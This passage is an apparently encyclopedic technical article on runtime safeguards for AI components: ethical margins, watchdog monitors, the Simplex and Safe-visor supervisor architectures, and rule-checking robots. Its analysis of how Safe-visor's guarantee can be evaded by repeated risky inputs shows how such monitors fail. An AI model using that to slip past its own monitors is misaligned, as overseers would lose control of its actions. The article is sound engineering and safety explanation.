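# Ethical Margins and Watchdog Components as Runtime Safeguards in AI Systems

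## What an ethical margin and a watchdog component are

An ethical margin is a buffer that keeps a running AI system short of a limit its designers set for ethical reasons. A watchdog component is a separate part of the same system that monitors the AI and can block, replace or stop its actions when the AI enters the margin or reaches the limit. Both are runtime safeguards, meaning they work while the system is in use, after initial training and testing. A hospital robot that must keep its distance from patients could have both, as could a program that sorts loan applications and must not reject one group far more often than another.

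Engineers used both ideas before researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, added the word "ethical". Their *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) collects design patterns, which are reusable solutions to recurring problems in software development, for people who build or oversee AI systems. The group drew its patterns from 205 academic items and 69 from industry and government, because it thought published lists of AI ethics principles gave developers little they could act on.

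### CSIRO's definitions

The ethical margin and the watchdog appear together in a pattern called the "ethical sandbox". A sandbox is an isolated environment for running software that nobody fully trusts yet. CSIRO's version duplicates the hardware and software of the whole system, and developers run the AI component inside it to see how the component behaves before they deploy it widely. Lu and colleagues define the ethical margin of the sandbox as the "maximal tolerable probability of violating the ethical requirements". Their watchdog limits how long the AI component may run. In their example, a self-driving vehicle's visual perception component is active for only five minutes, on purpose-built bridges.

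The definition gives no sample probability, no period over which to count violations and no method for estimating them. The five-minute figure has no derivation either. In an earlier version of the pattern, in *Responsible-AI-by-Design* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), it was ten minutes on special roads, so both numbers look like illustrations.

A watchdog could enforce an ethical margin by limiting how long a component runs, if the designers know how often the component breaches a requirement. Suppose that breaches occur at random, on average once per 100 hours of running. The chance of at least one breach in a run of *t* hours is then 1 − e^(−t/100), which for short runs is close to t/100. If the designers tolerate a 0.1% chance of a breach per run, the watchdog has to end each run after about six minutes. The time limit only reduces exposure to breaches. It does not distinguish good actions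 from bad ones, so it would not stop a breach in the first minute.

CSIRO also changed the meaning of the parts it borrowed. *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (2022), another CSIRO paper, credits the margin to work on the Safe-visor architecture, a design that supervises an untested controller while it steers a real machine. In that design, according to *Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Games* (2022), the user specifies the highest tolerable probability of violating a *safety* property. CSIRO replaced the safety property with ethical requirements. It also isolated the sandboxed component from the rest of the system, so a violation inside the sandbox should harm nobody, and the margin becomes something like a pass mark for a trial. The bridge example, with a vehicle presumably driving over it, fits the original idea better than it fits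 CSIRO's own description of a sandbox.

CSIRO's web page on the pattern, *RAI Sandbox* (RAI stands for responsible AI), includes the ethical margin but no watchdog. It lists two drawbacks. The sandbox may be hard to use for risks that are not easy to quantify, and duplicating the hardware and software either costs more or slows the system down. The page also names three known uses. Fastcase AI Sandbox is a secure platform where users upload and analyse data. Another product, called AI Sandbox, runs AI software and offers programming interfaces to it. The third is only a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which Norway's data protection agency gives organisations free guidance on personal data. As CSIRO describes them, none of the three sets an ethical margin, so the pattern is a proposal, and evidence for it has to come from systems that other people built under other names.

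### A margin needs something to measure

A margin can also be expressed in more familiar terms than probability, such as speed. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. In steady, level flight at a given weight, this happens below a known speed. Pilots therefore approach a runway well above that speed, and the difference between the two speeds is a stall margin.

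The example shows what must be in place for a margin to be meaningful. The aircraft has an instrument that measures airspeed, test pilots have found the speed at which the wing stalls, engineers know how large the instrument's error can be, and everyone agrees on what a stall is. A pilot without the instrument can still resolve to fly carefully, but that doesn't establish a margin.

Ethical limits such as "Respect the patient's dignity" often have no measurable quantity or threshold. Before designers can add a margin, someone has to turn the limit into an ethical requirement, which is a condition on the system's behaviour worded so that an observer can recognise a breach. The designers then need a quantity to measure and a threshold, the value at which the requirement counts as breached. "Do not come within half a metre of a patient uninvited" nearly meets these conditions, but it covers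 only a small part of dignity. A robot could comply with it and still humiliate people in other ways.

Once designers have a threshold *T*, they can set the margin as a distance *m* beyond it, such as 25 cm. The measured distance *x* must then satisfy x ≥ T + m at all times, and a single sensor reading is enough to check this at any moment. Alternatively, as CSIRO suggests, they can set a tolerated violation probability η, the highest chance of a breach they accept over a stated period. The requirement is then P(breach during the period) ≤ η.

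Designers can't measure a probability directly, so they need either a model of how the system and its surroundings behave or a long record of trials. A statistical rule of thumb is that after *n* independent trials without a breach, one can be 95% confident that the breach rate is below about 3/*n*. Claiming less than one breach in a thousand runs therefore requires around 3,000 runs without a breach under realistic conditions.

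### Timers and monitors

"Watchdog" also has two meanings. The older one is a watchdog timer, a hardware or software countdown that a computer must restart at regular intervals. If the program hangs and misses a restart, the countdown runs out and the timer resets the machine or switches its outputs to a safe state. Space probes carry these timers because nobody is there to reset the computer by hand. Programmers also use them to limit how long untrusted code can run, and CSIRO's five-minute watchdog is a timer of this kind.

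A timer can detect that a program has stopped responding, but it doesn't help when a program runs on schedule while driving a robot into someone's bed. The University of Nantes' *Watchdog*, a short pattern description based on a 2002 work by Douglass, describes the timer as useful against timing failures and deadlocks (programs that wait for one another forever) but too simple to protect a critical system alone.

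The source that CSIRO cites for its watchdog, Serban's 2019 position paper *Designing Safety Critical Software Systems to Manage Inherent Uncertainty*, is no more ambitious. It discusses neural networks that learn to turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Such a network has no internal parts to inspect, and it outputs probabilities over a huge number of possible answers, so fault detection is reduced to checking whether the system is online, much as a watchdog does. Serban thinks watchdogs can suffice where designers make other components fully responsible for safety, though those components then become more complex. The paper reports no tests, and Serban acknowledges in the conclusion that it doesn't present a finished pattern.

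In its newer meaning, a watchdog is a monitor that checks behaviour. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to the field, uses "monitor or watchdog" for a component that checks for imminent violations of a safety constraint, with a backup controller ready to take over. Designers need this kind of watchdog to enforce a margin on what a system does rather than on how long it runs. It makes sense to call the monitor a "watchdog component" and the clock a "watchdog timer".

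### The Simplex architecture

Most watchdog components follow an arrangement that Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Sha called it the Simplex architecture. One cycle of it goes like this:

1. The AI component, or any other controller too complex to verify, proposes an action.
2. A monitor measures the state of the system and predicts where the action would lead.
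3. A decision rule compares the prediction with a boundary. If the predicted state is inside, the action goes through unchanged.
4. If it is outside, the system carries out a fallback: a simpler action, or the command of a simpler controller, that engineers understand well.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the decision rule in compact form:

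$$u_{\text{act}} = \begin{cases} u_{\text{des}} & \text{if the predicted next state lies in } C_S \\ u_{\text{b}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $u_{\text{des}}$ is the desired command from the complex controller, $u_{\text{b}}$ is the backup command, $u_{\text{act}}$ is the command the machine receives, and $C_S$ is the set of safe states.

A toy example in Sha (2008), *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, shows why this can work without trusting the complex part. The system uses a fast sorting program that may contain undiscovered errors, and keeps bubble sort, which is slower but proven correct, as a backup. The fast program can rearrange the items of a list but not add, delete or alter any, and the system then checks in a single pass that the result is in order. A timer runs alongside. If the fast program is late or its result is wrong,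 bubble sort sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct and usually arrives quickly. The timer and the order check are the two kinds of watchdog, and each catches a failure that the other would miss.

Machines in the physical world are harder to safeguard, because often nobody can check whether a steering command is correct. Sha uses a weaker test, which rejects any command that might take the system out of the region where the simple controller can keep it stable, and accepts the rest without requiring proof that they are correct. In the Boeing 777, for example, the normal flight controller is new and complex, while the secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that have been in service for more than 25 years. The aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

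The rule cannot wait until the system is at the limit to switch to the fallback. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's article, compares waiting that long to stopping a car just before it hits the wall. The switch has to happen at the edge of a smaller *recovery region*, the set of states from which the fallback can still keep the system within its limits. To find one, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that, like energy in a system with friction, only decreases while the fallback is in control. The states in which this quantity is below a fixed value form a region that the system cannot leave under the fallback. In Sha's method this region is an ellipsoid, and software searches for the largest one that fits inside the limits. The strip between the ellipsoid and the limits is a margin in the sense of a distance, and its size follows from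 the system's dynamics rather than from a judgment about what is prudent.

Researchers disagree about how much that strip restricts the complex controller. According to Foo, the complex controller generally has a smaller stable range than the simple one, so the simple one does not restrict it. Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues (2021), in *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, object that the ellipsoids are usually very conservative and restrict the complex controller unnecessarily. The objection seems right at least for AI components, because people install them to do things that the simple controller cannot, and an ellipsoid is a crude fit for most sets of limits.

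For the guarantee to hold, Sha asks engineers to verify that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part or the switching software, that the simple part always runs in time, and that it works correctly despite every fault the designers have allowed for. The system also needs an acceptable fallback. Serban points out that not every system can reach safety by stopping. A car's brakes, for example, cannot simply stop working, though they can fail gradually while the driver finds a place to pull over. Ethical requirements raise the same difficulty, because a fallback can be simple and fully understood by engineers but still unfair, as refusing every loan would be.

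Engineers still build on Simplex. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) reviews it alongside newer methods and recommends it when computing power and time are limited, because several of the alternatives need heavy calculation at every step. Most of the work concerns physical safety. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that earlier safeguards for self-driving cars deal mainly with risks such as collisions and leaving the road, and adds checks on whether a command keeps the vehicle out of restricted regions and within its remaining budget. The decision rule can use any condition a computer can evaluate in time, not only collision risk. Whether an ethical requirement can be written as such a condition is a harder question.

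### A care robot in a corridor

Take a robot that brings meals and medicine to people in a care home. The ethical requirement is that it may not come within 0.5 m of a person uninvited, so the threshold is 0.5 m. Its distance sensor can be wrong by up to 0.05 m. It travels at 0.5 m/s, and from the moment the watchdog component intervenes it needs 0.4 s to come to a standstill. In the worst case it covers that time at full speed, which is 0.2 m. The watchdog must therefore act when the sensor reads

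0.5 + 0.05 + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.75 m.

The ethical margin is 0.25 m, most of which is stopping distance. Each extra tenth of a second the watchdog takes adds 5 cm to the margin.

The calculation treats 0.05 m as the maximum error, but real sensors seldom have a firm maximum. If the errors instead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05 m, and the robot uses its full stopping distance, an allowance of 0.05 m fails in about 16% of close approaches. Tripling the allowance to 0.15 m, so that the watchdog acts at 0.85 m, reduces this to 0.13%, or about one approach in 740. With 20 such approaches a day and independent errors, the chance of at least one breach in a 30-day month is still about 56%. A tolerated violation probability therefore means little without the period it covers.

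A larger margin would keep the robot further from residents, but it would also make the robot stop more often. In a corridor 1.9 m wide, a resident standing against one wall and a robot passing along the other each take up half a metre, which leaves a gap of 0.9 m between them. With the watchdog set to act at 0.75 m, the robot can pass. If the designers double the margin, the watchdog acts at 1 m, so the robot stops and waits until the resident moves, and someone further down the corridor gets their medicine late. With a very large margin, the robot would never crowd anyone, but it would hardly ever leave its charging station.

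Slowing down can let the robot pass through a narrow gap without changing the threshold. If the watchdog calculates the stopping distance from the robot's actual speed *v*, it must act at 0.55 + 0.4*v* metres. In a corridor 1.7 m wide the gap is 0.7 m, which is too narrow at full speed. At 0.2 m/s the watchdog acts at 0.63 m, so the robot can pass. The region beyond 0.55 + 0.4*v* metres is the robot's recovery region, in Sha's sense.

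A sensor can measure the distance in this example, but it is much harder to determine whether an approach is "uninvited". When a resident walks up to the robot, the reading drops below 0.5 m even though neither has broken a rule. The robot should come closer if someone beckons, but not if that person waves it away. A range sensor cannot tell these situations apart. The designers could accept only a button press as an invitation. That would make the requirement checkable, but residents who cannot reach the button or have forgotten what it is for would be unable to invite the robot closer.

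### How to measure a watchdog

Five measures make it possible to compare watchdog components as different as a robot's distance monitor and a chatbot filter. Suppose the care robot proposes 1,000 moves in a day, 20 of which would breach the requirement. The watchdog blocks 19 of those 20, and also blocks 49 of the 980 acceptable moves.

| Measure | Meaning | Care robot |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | Share of acceptable outputs that the watchdog wrongly blocks | 49 of 980, or 5% |
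| Miss rate | Share of unacceptable outputs that it lets through | 1 of 20, or 5% |
| Intervention rate | Share of all outputs that it overrides | 68 of 1,000, or 6.8% |
| Delay | Time from an unacceptable output until the intervention has taken effect | 0.4 s |
| Overhead | Extra time, computing or equipment that the safeguard needs | A second sensor and processor |

Although both error rates are 5%, 49 of the 68 interventions, or 72%, were needless. This happens whenever breaches are rare, because a small share of the many acceptable outputs outnumbers the few bad ones. People who work beside the robot will see mostly needless stops, and they may try to switch the watchdog off.

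A larger margin affects both error rates, because the watchdog catches more moves that would have ended in a breach but also blocks more that would have stopped just short of one. Comparing two watchdogs by miss rate alone is therefore not very informative, since either could reach zero by blocking everything. The intervention rate is also ambiguous, because a low rate may mean that the AI component is well behaved or that the watchdog is missing breaches.

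Control engineers also consider factors that these counts leave out. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* evaluates safeguards by lost performance and computing requirements, which the table roughly covers, and by the strength of the formal guarantee and the effort of certification. A proof can cap the miss rate in advance, as long as its assumptions about sensors and surroundings hold. Without a proof, the miss rate is the hardest of the five to determine, because the watchdog's log contains every intervention but none of the breaches it missed. Someone has to look for those by other means.

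## A supervisor for untested controllers: the Safe-visor architecture

CSIRO took its definition of the ethical margin from control engineers working on a narrower problem. Bingzhuo Zhong of the Technical University of Munich and several colleagues wanted to let neural networks and other unverified controllers steer machines in noisy surroundings, where the same command can have different results. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Zamani and Caccamo, 2021) describes the first version of their solution, which they presented at a conference in 2019. The architecture adds a safety advisor and a supervisor to the untested controller, hence the name "Safe-visor".

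### The advisor and the supervisor

The unverified controller does the machine's main task, such as following a vehicle. It can be any program, because the method requires no knowledge of how it works. At each step it proposes an input, for example a heater setting or an acceleration.

As the fallback, the safety advisor chooses the input that gives the machine the lowest chance of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed period. Unlike the simple controller in Sha's Simplex architecture, it doesn't have to be able to perform the machine's task.

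Engineers compute the advisor in advance. They divide the safe range into small cells and calculate, for each cell and each input, the probability of landing in every other cell one step later. Then they work backwards from the end of the period. With no steps left, the chance of failure in a safe cell is zero. With one step left, it is the chance that noise pushes the machine out of the safe range despite the best available input. In general, if $V_n(x)$ is the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within *n* steps from cell *x*, and $T(y \mid x,u)$ is the probability that input *u* takes the machine from *x* to *y*, then for every safe cell

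$$V_{n+1}(x) = \min_u \sum_y V_n(y)\,T(y \mid x,u)$$

where *V* is always 1 for an unsafe state. The result is a table in which the advisor looks up the best input for each cell and time.

At every step, the supervisor either passes the controller's input to the machine or substitutes the advisor's. Zhong and colleagues call it "history-based" because its decisions depend on the risks the machine has already run.

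### A probability that the system uses up

Let ρ be the tolerated violation probability for the whole period. At step *k*, the supervisor accepts an input *u* only if

$$\prod_{t=1}^{k}(1-r_t)\;\times\;\bigl(1-f_k(u)\bigr)\;\ge\;1-\rho$$

Here $r_t$ is the probability, calculated just before step *t*, that this step would end in an unsafe state. The future risk $f_k(u)$ is the probability of reaching an unsafe state later in the period if the machine uses *u* now and follows the advisor afterwards. In words, the probability of having stayed safe so far, multiplied by the probability of staying safe if the advisor takes over after *u*, must be at least 1 − ρ.

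Suppose ρ is 1% and the product for the past steps is 0.996. If the controller proposes an input with a future risk of 0.5%, the result is 0.996 × 0.995 = 0.991, which is above 0.99, so the supervisor accepts the input. With a future risk of 0.8%, the result is 0.988, and the machine receives the advisor's input instead. The highest future risk that would pass at this point is about 0.6%.

The tolerated violation probability therefore works as an allowance for the whole period, unlike a distance margin of 25 cm, which is the same at every encounter. Each risky step lowers the past product, even if nothing goes wrong, and the product can never rise again. The advisor's own steps also use up some of the allowance. If the product reaches 0.99, the supervisor must reject every input that carries any risk until the period ends.

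The supervisor tests each input as if it were the last one it would accept, so the guarantee does not depend on predicting what the controller will propose later. It uses the table of the advisor's risk from every cell to calculate the risk of accepting this input and then handing control to the advisor permanently. If that risk is within the bound, the system can use the input and still has an acceptable way to finish. At the next step the supervisor repeats the test with the new state, and if the new input fails, the advisor takes over as planned. Zhong and colleagues state as a theorem that the probability of reaching an unsafe state during the period is at most ρ.

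### A gap in the guarantee

The proof has a gap that matters when danger is delayed. The past product counts only the chance of entering an unsafe state on the next step. Imagine a robot at the top of a staircase that would be safe if it stood still. Its controller proposes a shuffle that has a 1% chance of starting a slide, and the slide ends over the edge one step later, whatever the advisor does. With ρ at 1%, the test gives 1 × 0.99, so the supervisor accepts. If the robot doesn't slide, the past product is still 1, because the chance of falling on that step was zero, and the supervisor accepts the same shuffle again. In a period of 40 steps, the robot can shuffle 39 times, and its chance of falling is about 32%.

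The proof assumes that the inequality holds along every possible path, but the supervisor enforces it only at steps where it accepts an input. In the first paper, Zhong and colleagues reduce the problem by choosing a period short enough for the advisor to meet ρ from every safe cell, which rules out hopeless positions like the slide. The later versions use the same two factors but require the advisor to meet ρ only from the starting states. Hopeless positions can arise in ordinary situations. For example, a drone moving outwards at 0.4 m/s needs 3.2 cm to stop if it can brake at 2.5 m/s², so it will cross its limit if it is only 1 cm inside.

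This seems fixable. The supervisor could keep a running total of the risk, including delayed risk, that each accepted input adds compared with the advisor's choice. It would stop accepting risky inputs once the total reached ρ minus the advisor's own risk at the start. In the staircase example, the first shuffle would bring the total to that limit.

### Simulations with bad controllers

Zhong and colleagues tested the first version on two simulated problems, running each a million times. In one, a heater had to keep a room between 19 and 21°C for six hours while it was −1°C outside. In the other, a traffic light had to keep the density of cars on a stretch of road below 20. They chose controllers that were certain to fail. One never switched the heater on, and the other alternated between red and green regardless of traffic.

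The table also includes a simulated electric motor from the later journal article by Zhong and colleagues. Its controller was a neural network trained to hold the motor at a target speed.

| | Room temperature | Traffic | Electric motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerated violation probability | 1% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Period | 6 hours | 13.6 hours | 7 minutes |
| Runs that stayed safe with the supervisor | 99.02% | 99.958% | 100% |
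| With the controller alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With the advisor alone | 99.18% | 99.989% | 100% |
| Controller inputs accepted | 19.12% | 8.51% | 84.73% |
| Average time per check | 33 microseconds | 32 microseconds | 378 microseconds |

In the room example, each run began at 19.01°C, just above the 19°C limit. Even with the heater on full, the predicted temperature after the first nine-minute step is about 19.5°C, and noise leaves a 0.6% chance that the room is below 19°C by then. That uses more than half of the 1% allowance before the controller has any influence. The advisor alone failed in 0.82% of runs and the supervised system in 0.98%, so letting the bad controller make a fifth of the decisions raised the failure rate by 0.16 percentage points. The supervisor used nearly all of the allowance, which is appropriate if the designers were willing to accept that much risk.

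The traffic result is harder to trust because the published parameters cannot all be right, and one is probably a misprint. Even if the light were always red, the published equation would give a density that averages 15 with a standard deviation of about 1.8. The density would pass 20 many times in the 8,186 steps of a run, yet the advisor supposedly prevented this in 99.989% of runs.

Neither experiment shows that the supervised system is useful. The advisor alone was slightly safer in both, and accepting a command to leave the heater off achieves nothing useful. Bad controllers are a sensible choice for testing whether the bound holds, but the case for Safe-visor depends on controllers that do something the advisor cannot. The motor experiment comes closer to showing that supervision is useful. Its network failed in every run on its own, perhaps because the target speed was sometimes close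 to the permitted minimum, but it still made most of the decisions under supervision.

### A drone on real hardware

The first version also ignored the error that comes from dividing a continuous range into cells, so its guarantee applied only to the simplified model, and only experiments could confirm it for the original system. Zhong and colleagues corrected this in the journal article by calculating how far the real machine can drift from the cell model and treating a cell as safe only if every real position within that distance is safe too. Before estimating any risk, the supervisor now also rejects any input after which the cell model could no longer follow the machine closely enough.

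*Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Games*, the 2022 paper that CSIRO's definition most closely resembles, applied this design to a physical machine for the first time. A small four-rotor drone had to follow a ground vehicle for one minute, with ten decisions a second, staying within half a metre of it along both the north–south and east–west axes. On the north–south axis, once the drone had come within 30 cm, it also had to be within 40 cm a tenth of a second later and within 45 cm a tenth after that. The maximum allowed probability of a violation was 1% on each axis.

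A motion-capture system supplied the drone's position and velocity. *Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Games* models the vehicle as an opponent that may accelerate in the worst possible way, up to 0.6 m/s². The bound is meant to hold however the vehicle moves within that limit, so nobody has to predict its route.

A neural network trained in simulation controlled the drone. The drone stayed within its limits with the supervisor but left the permitted range on the north–south axis without it. However, the supervisor accepted only 2.5% of the network's inputs on the east–west axis and 8% on the north–south axis, so the advisor supplied nearly all the inputs that flew the drone.

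*Towards Safe AI* (Zhong, Cao and colleagues, 2023) gives more detail about what appears to be the same experiment, since the acceptance rates and computing times are identical. It reports that the drone met its requirements 100% of the time with the supervisor and 0% without, where the 2022 paper had entered "N.A.". Neither paper gives the number of flights. The acceptance rates correspond to exactly 15 and 48 of the 600 decisions in a minute, which would fit a single flight. Showing by trial alone that the breach rate is below 1% would take about 300 flights without a breach, so the hardware test provides very little evidence about the breach rate, though it does show that the supervisor can run on a real machine.

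The same kind of network had done much better in simulation. In 10,000 simulated runs, Zhong and colleagues found that the supervisor accepted more than 92% of the network's inputs on both axes. The network also stayed within the limits every time without supervision, so all of the rejections were false alarms. They attribute these to the worst-case assumption about the vehicle. They suspect that the network did worse on the real drone because its training had included no noise or disturbances.

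A low acceptance rate doesn't prove that the rejected inputs were dangerous. In the 2022 simulations, the supervisor accepted about 70% of the inputs from a controller that chose its accelerations at random, a far higher share than it accepted from the trained network on hardware. Some of the network's inputs may have failed the preliminary check on the cell model rather than the risk test, and the published figures don't separate the two kinds of rejection.

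The advisors for the two axes took 1.2 and 5.2 hours to compute, and each check during flight took about 3 to 4 milliseconds. These computing demands are modest, but they rise steeply with the number of variables. For a model of two cars with three variables, Zhong and colleagues estimate that a million cells would require about 149,000 gigabytes of memory. They cut this to 1.55 megabytes by reducing the model to a single variable, which is possible only when the other variables matter little.

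### Keeping a secret

The group's version for secrecy is the closest it has come to a requirement that isn't about physical safety. In *Towards Trustworthy AI* (December 2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues simulated a drone that had to stay in a permitted area without revealing whether it had started from a secret location. An observer knows how the drone works and tracks its position from a distance, to within 2 metres.

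The supervisor tracks an imaginary second drone that started from a non-secret location. It accepts an input from the controller only if the imaginary drone could make a move that keeps it within 2 metres of the real one, so an observer can never rule out that the real drone started from a non-secret location. In 300 runs from secret starting points, the secret stayed hidden in every run with the supervisor and in 71.66% of runs without it. The supervisor accepted 30.78% of the controller's inputs.

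This version assumes no noise, so it has no tolerated violation probability, and the margin is again a distance. But it shows that the unsafe set can be something other than a collision. Zhong and colleagues could write the requirement as a condition because they had specified the secret, what the watcher knows and how accurate the observations are, none of which is specified by a promise to "respect privacy".

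The group's project page, *Safe-sec-visor Architecture for Cyber-Physical Systems*, lists five papers from 2019 to December 2023. Engineers elsewhere still use the same division of labour. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies it to learned controllers and suggests that the monitor restrict single actions after a minor violation and hand over control completely after a serious one. In *ADMITBench* (2026), a language model advising on an industrial process proposes an action, and an independent evaluator decides whether the action is admissible and identifies the first check it fails. However, ADMITBench only tests models and offers none of the formal guarantees of a runtime safeguard.

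### Which ethical requirements fit

To use Safe-visor, designers need a model that gives the probability of each outcome of each input, a complete view of the system's state, a fixed period and a precise set of unsafe states. Some ethical requirements meet these conditions, and for those, CSIRO's switch from safety to ethical requirements doesn't change the equations. For example, keeping bedrooms above 19°C in a home for frail people is a moral duty as well as a technical specification, and the room simulation would apply unchanged.

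The care robot that must keep half a metre away from people is a harder case. Its designers could assume, as Zhong and colleagues do for the ground vehicle, that a resident may move in the worst direction within known limits. That would restrict the robot's movement in a narrow corridor, because it would always need space to back away. The designers would also need to know whether an approach was invited. The robot's sensor cannot detect this, and Zhong and colleagues leave systems with a partly hidden state to future work.

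Most software that deals with people lacks the model that the Safe-visor architecture requires. Nobody can write down the probability that a given sentence will humiliate a given person, or predict what state that person will be in ten sentences later. Developers can estimate an overall breach rate from past conversations, but the supervisor needs a figure for every input in every state, including those that have never occurred. There would also be too many variables for any method that divides the possibilities into cells.

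Even where the method fits, the bound can be misleading. The room's 1% covers only six hours, and with four such periods a day, the chance of at least one cold spell in a 30-day month could be about 70%. The figure also doesn't show whom the breaches affect. If a care home has 100 rooms and the 1% applies to a room picked at random, one room with a draughty window could be cold every night without exceeding the 1%. Zhong and colleagues treat ρ as a compromise between safety and getting the job done, which the user chooses. With an ethical requirement, someone has to decide how many breaches are acceptable and defend that number to the people affected.

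### A live machine or an isolated trial

Zhong and colleagues borrowed the word "sandbox" from computer security, but they distinguish Safe-visor from an isolated test environment. Their untested controller operates the live machine, so the supervisor has to check every input and have a fallback ready. In CSIRO's isolated trial, developers can let the component fail and compare its failure rate with the margin.

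The isolated version needs much less mathematics, because nobody has to calculate transition probabilities or design an advisor. People can also judge the results afterwards, including whether a resident welcomed the robot's approach. It therefore suits many ethical requirements that Safe-visor cannot handle. But it offers no protection after release, and the result holds only if the trial resembles real conditions.

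The drone's network completed 10,000 simulated runs without a breach, which by the usual rule of thumb puts its breach rate below 0.03% under those conditions. On the real drone, however, it broke the limits. A developer who had used the simulation as a sandbox, with an ethical margin of 1%, would have approved the network for release.

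## Robots that check their actions against ethical rules

Safe-visor needs a probability for every outcome of every input, and nobody can supply these for most encounters between robots and people. Roboticists interested in ethics have mostly written explicit rules instead. Checking a rule such as "do not share a patient's data without consent" requires a reliable record of who has consented, but not a model of the future.

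### A governor for armed robots

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and two colleagues built an early rule-checker in 2009 for a simulated armed drone. They named it the ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that chooses the drone's actions and the hardware that carries them out, and it blocks any lethal action that fails one of its checks.

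The governor first checks a proposed attack against prohibitions taken from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. A single violation blocks the attack. The governor then checks whether the rules of engagement require the drone to attack, because the absence of a prohibition isn't enough. Finally, it searches the available weapons and release points for a combination that keeps civilian casualties and damage to buildings below a limit that rises with the target's military importance. If any check fails, the drone continues its mission without firing.

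Arkin's group described two simulated scenarios and gave no success rates. In one, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In the other, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, an apartment block and a taxi. The governor selected a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but could kill the people in the taxi. This release point met every constraint because one of them allows harm up to a limit. The algorithm also starts with the most effective weapon and tries a weaker one only if no release point is acceptable. It therefore never evaluated a small missile, which might have spared the taxi but would have had a much lower chance of destroying the convoy.

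The governor uses something like an ethical margin to handle doubt. The drone's perception software attaches a certainty to each identification, such as "combatant", and the drone may attack only if the certainty exceeds a threshold that its operators set before the mission. If the stated certainties are accurate, a drone with a 95% threshold would misidentify at most about one target in 20. But the design assumes that robots will one day identify targets accurately in the confusion of war, which the demonstrations did not test. Arkin told Hyman, a science and technology writer, that he had handed in the project with little or no feedback and didn't know whether the US Defense Department would use it.

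### A robot that simulates before it acts

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two projects that had put even limited moral principles into real robots. One was Winfield's own, at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a small wheeled robot with a "consequence engine", a simulator that tries out possible moves before the robot makes one. A second robot, standing in for a human, could avoid obstacles but was heading for a virtual hole in the floor that it could not detect.

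Every half second, the consequence engine simulated about 30 possible moves, looking ten seconds ahead, and estimated the danger to both robots. Under the basic rule, if all moves leave the human equally safe, the robot chooses one that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the move that is least dangerous for the human, even at some risk to itself. In the paper's worked example, which rates danger from 0 to 10, the robot accepts a gentle collision, rated 4 for both parties, because any other move would let the human fall into the hole, rated 10.

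The look-ahead works as a margin. The "human" robot covered about 70 cm in ten seconds, so the engine could detect the danger while that robot was still up to 70 cm from the hole. With one robot to save, the rescuer succeeded in every run. It drove into that robot's path, and the robot's obstacle avoidance turned it away from the hole.

The robot did much worse when two others headed for the hole at once. In 33 runs, it saved at least one of them in about 58% and both in 9%. The engine made a new decision every half second, and nothing committed the robot to its previous choice. In one failed run, it turned towards both robots and reached neither in time, which Winfield (2014) called "dithering" on his blog. The successes came largely from small differences in timing and starting position that happened to break the tie. A coin toss at the start would probably have saved more robots, but Winfield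 and colleagues deliberately left out any such rule because they thought it should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds.

The experiment relied on an external tracking system to locate the robots, a laptop to run the simulations, and engineers who had programmed the hole into the simulator in advance. The robot would not have noticed an unfamiliar hazard. Winfield did not claim that an ethicist would accept the robot as ethical in any formal sense.

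### Rules with exceptions

In both early designs, the engineers chose the rules themselves. More recent work uses SLEEC rules, which lawyers, ethicists and engineers can write together in a standard form. The name stands for the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms that the rules express. Under each rule, *if* a condition holds, *then* the robot must do something, *unless* an exception applies, in which case it must do something else.

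Most research on SLEEC rules has dealt with writing them and finding contradictions before anyone builds the robot. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents SLEEC@run.time, a system that enforces the rules while a robot is working. Its example is a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre that helps patients with diabetes exercise and keep to a diet. Each patient wears a smartwatch that sends the robot their heart rate, activity and glucose trends. Nine rules cover matters such as privacy, meals and requests for medical data.

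The rule for an exercise session, slightly shortened, is:

- If the patient is not exercising, then show the next exercise after one minute,
- unless the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, in which case encourage them,
- unless they have already had encouragement, in which case ask for their input on the screen,
- unless they have physical problems resulting from the exercises, in which case tell them that the session is suspended and alert the nurse.

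Each exception changes the balance between ethical principles. Encouraging the patient serves their health. Asking the question on the screen gives up some of that benefit to respect the patient's own choice, and alerting the nurse puts avoiding harm first.

The exceptions are nested, so an exception counts only if the conditions of all the earlier ones hold too. If $C_0$ is the rule's first condition, $C_1$, $C_2$ and so on are the exceptions, and $O_i$ is the response attached to $C_i$, the robot must carry out $O_i$ when

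$$C_0 \wedge C_1 \wedge \dots \wedge C_i \wedge \neg C_{i+1}$$

is true. For the last exception there is no $C_{i+1}$ to rule out. Applied to the exercise rule, this gives the following results.

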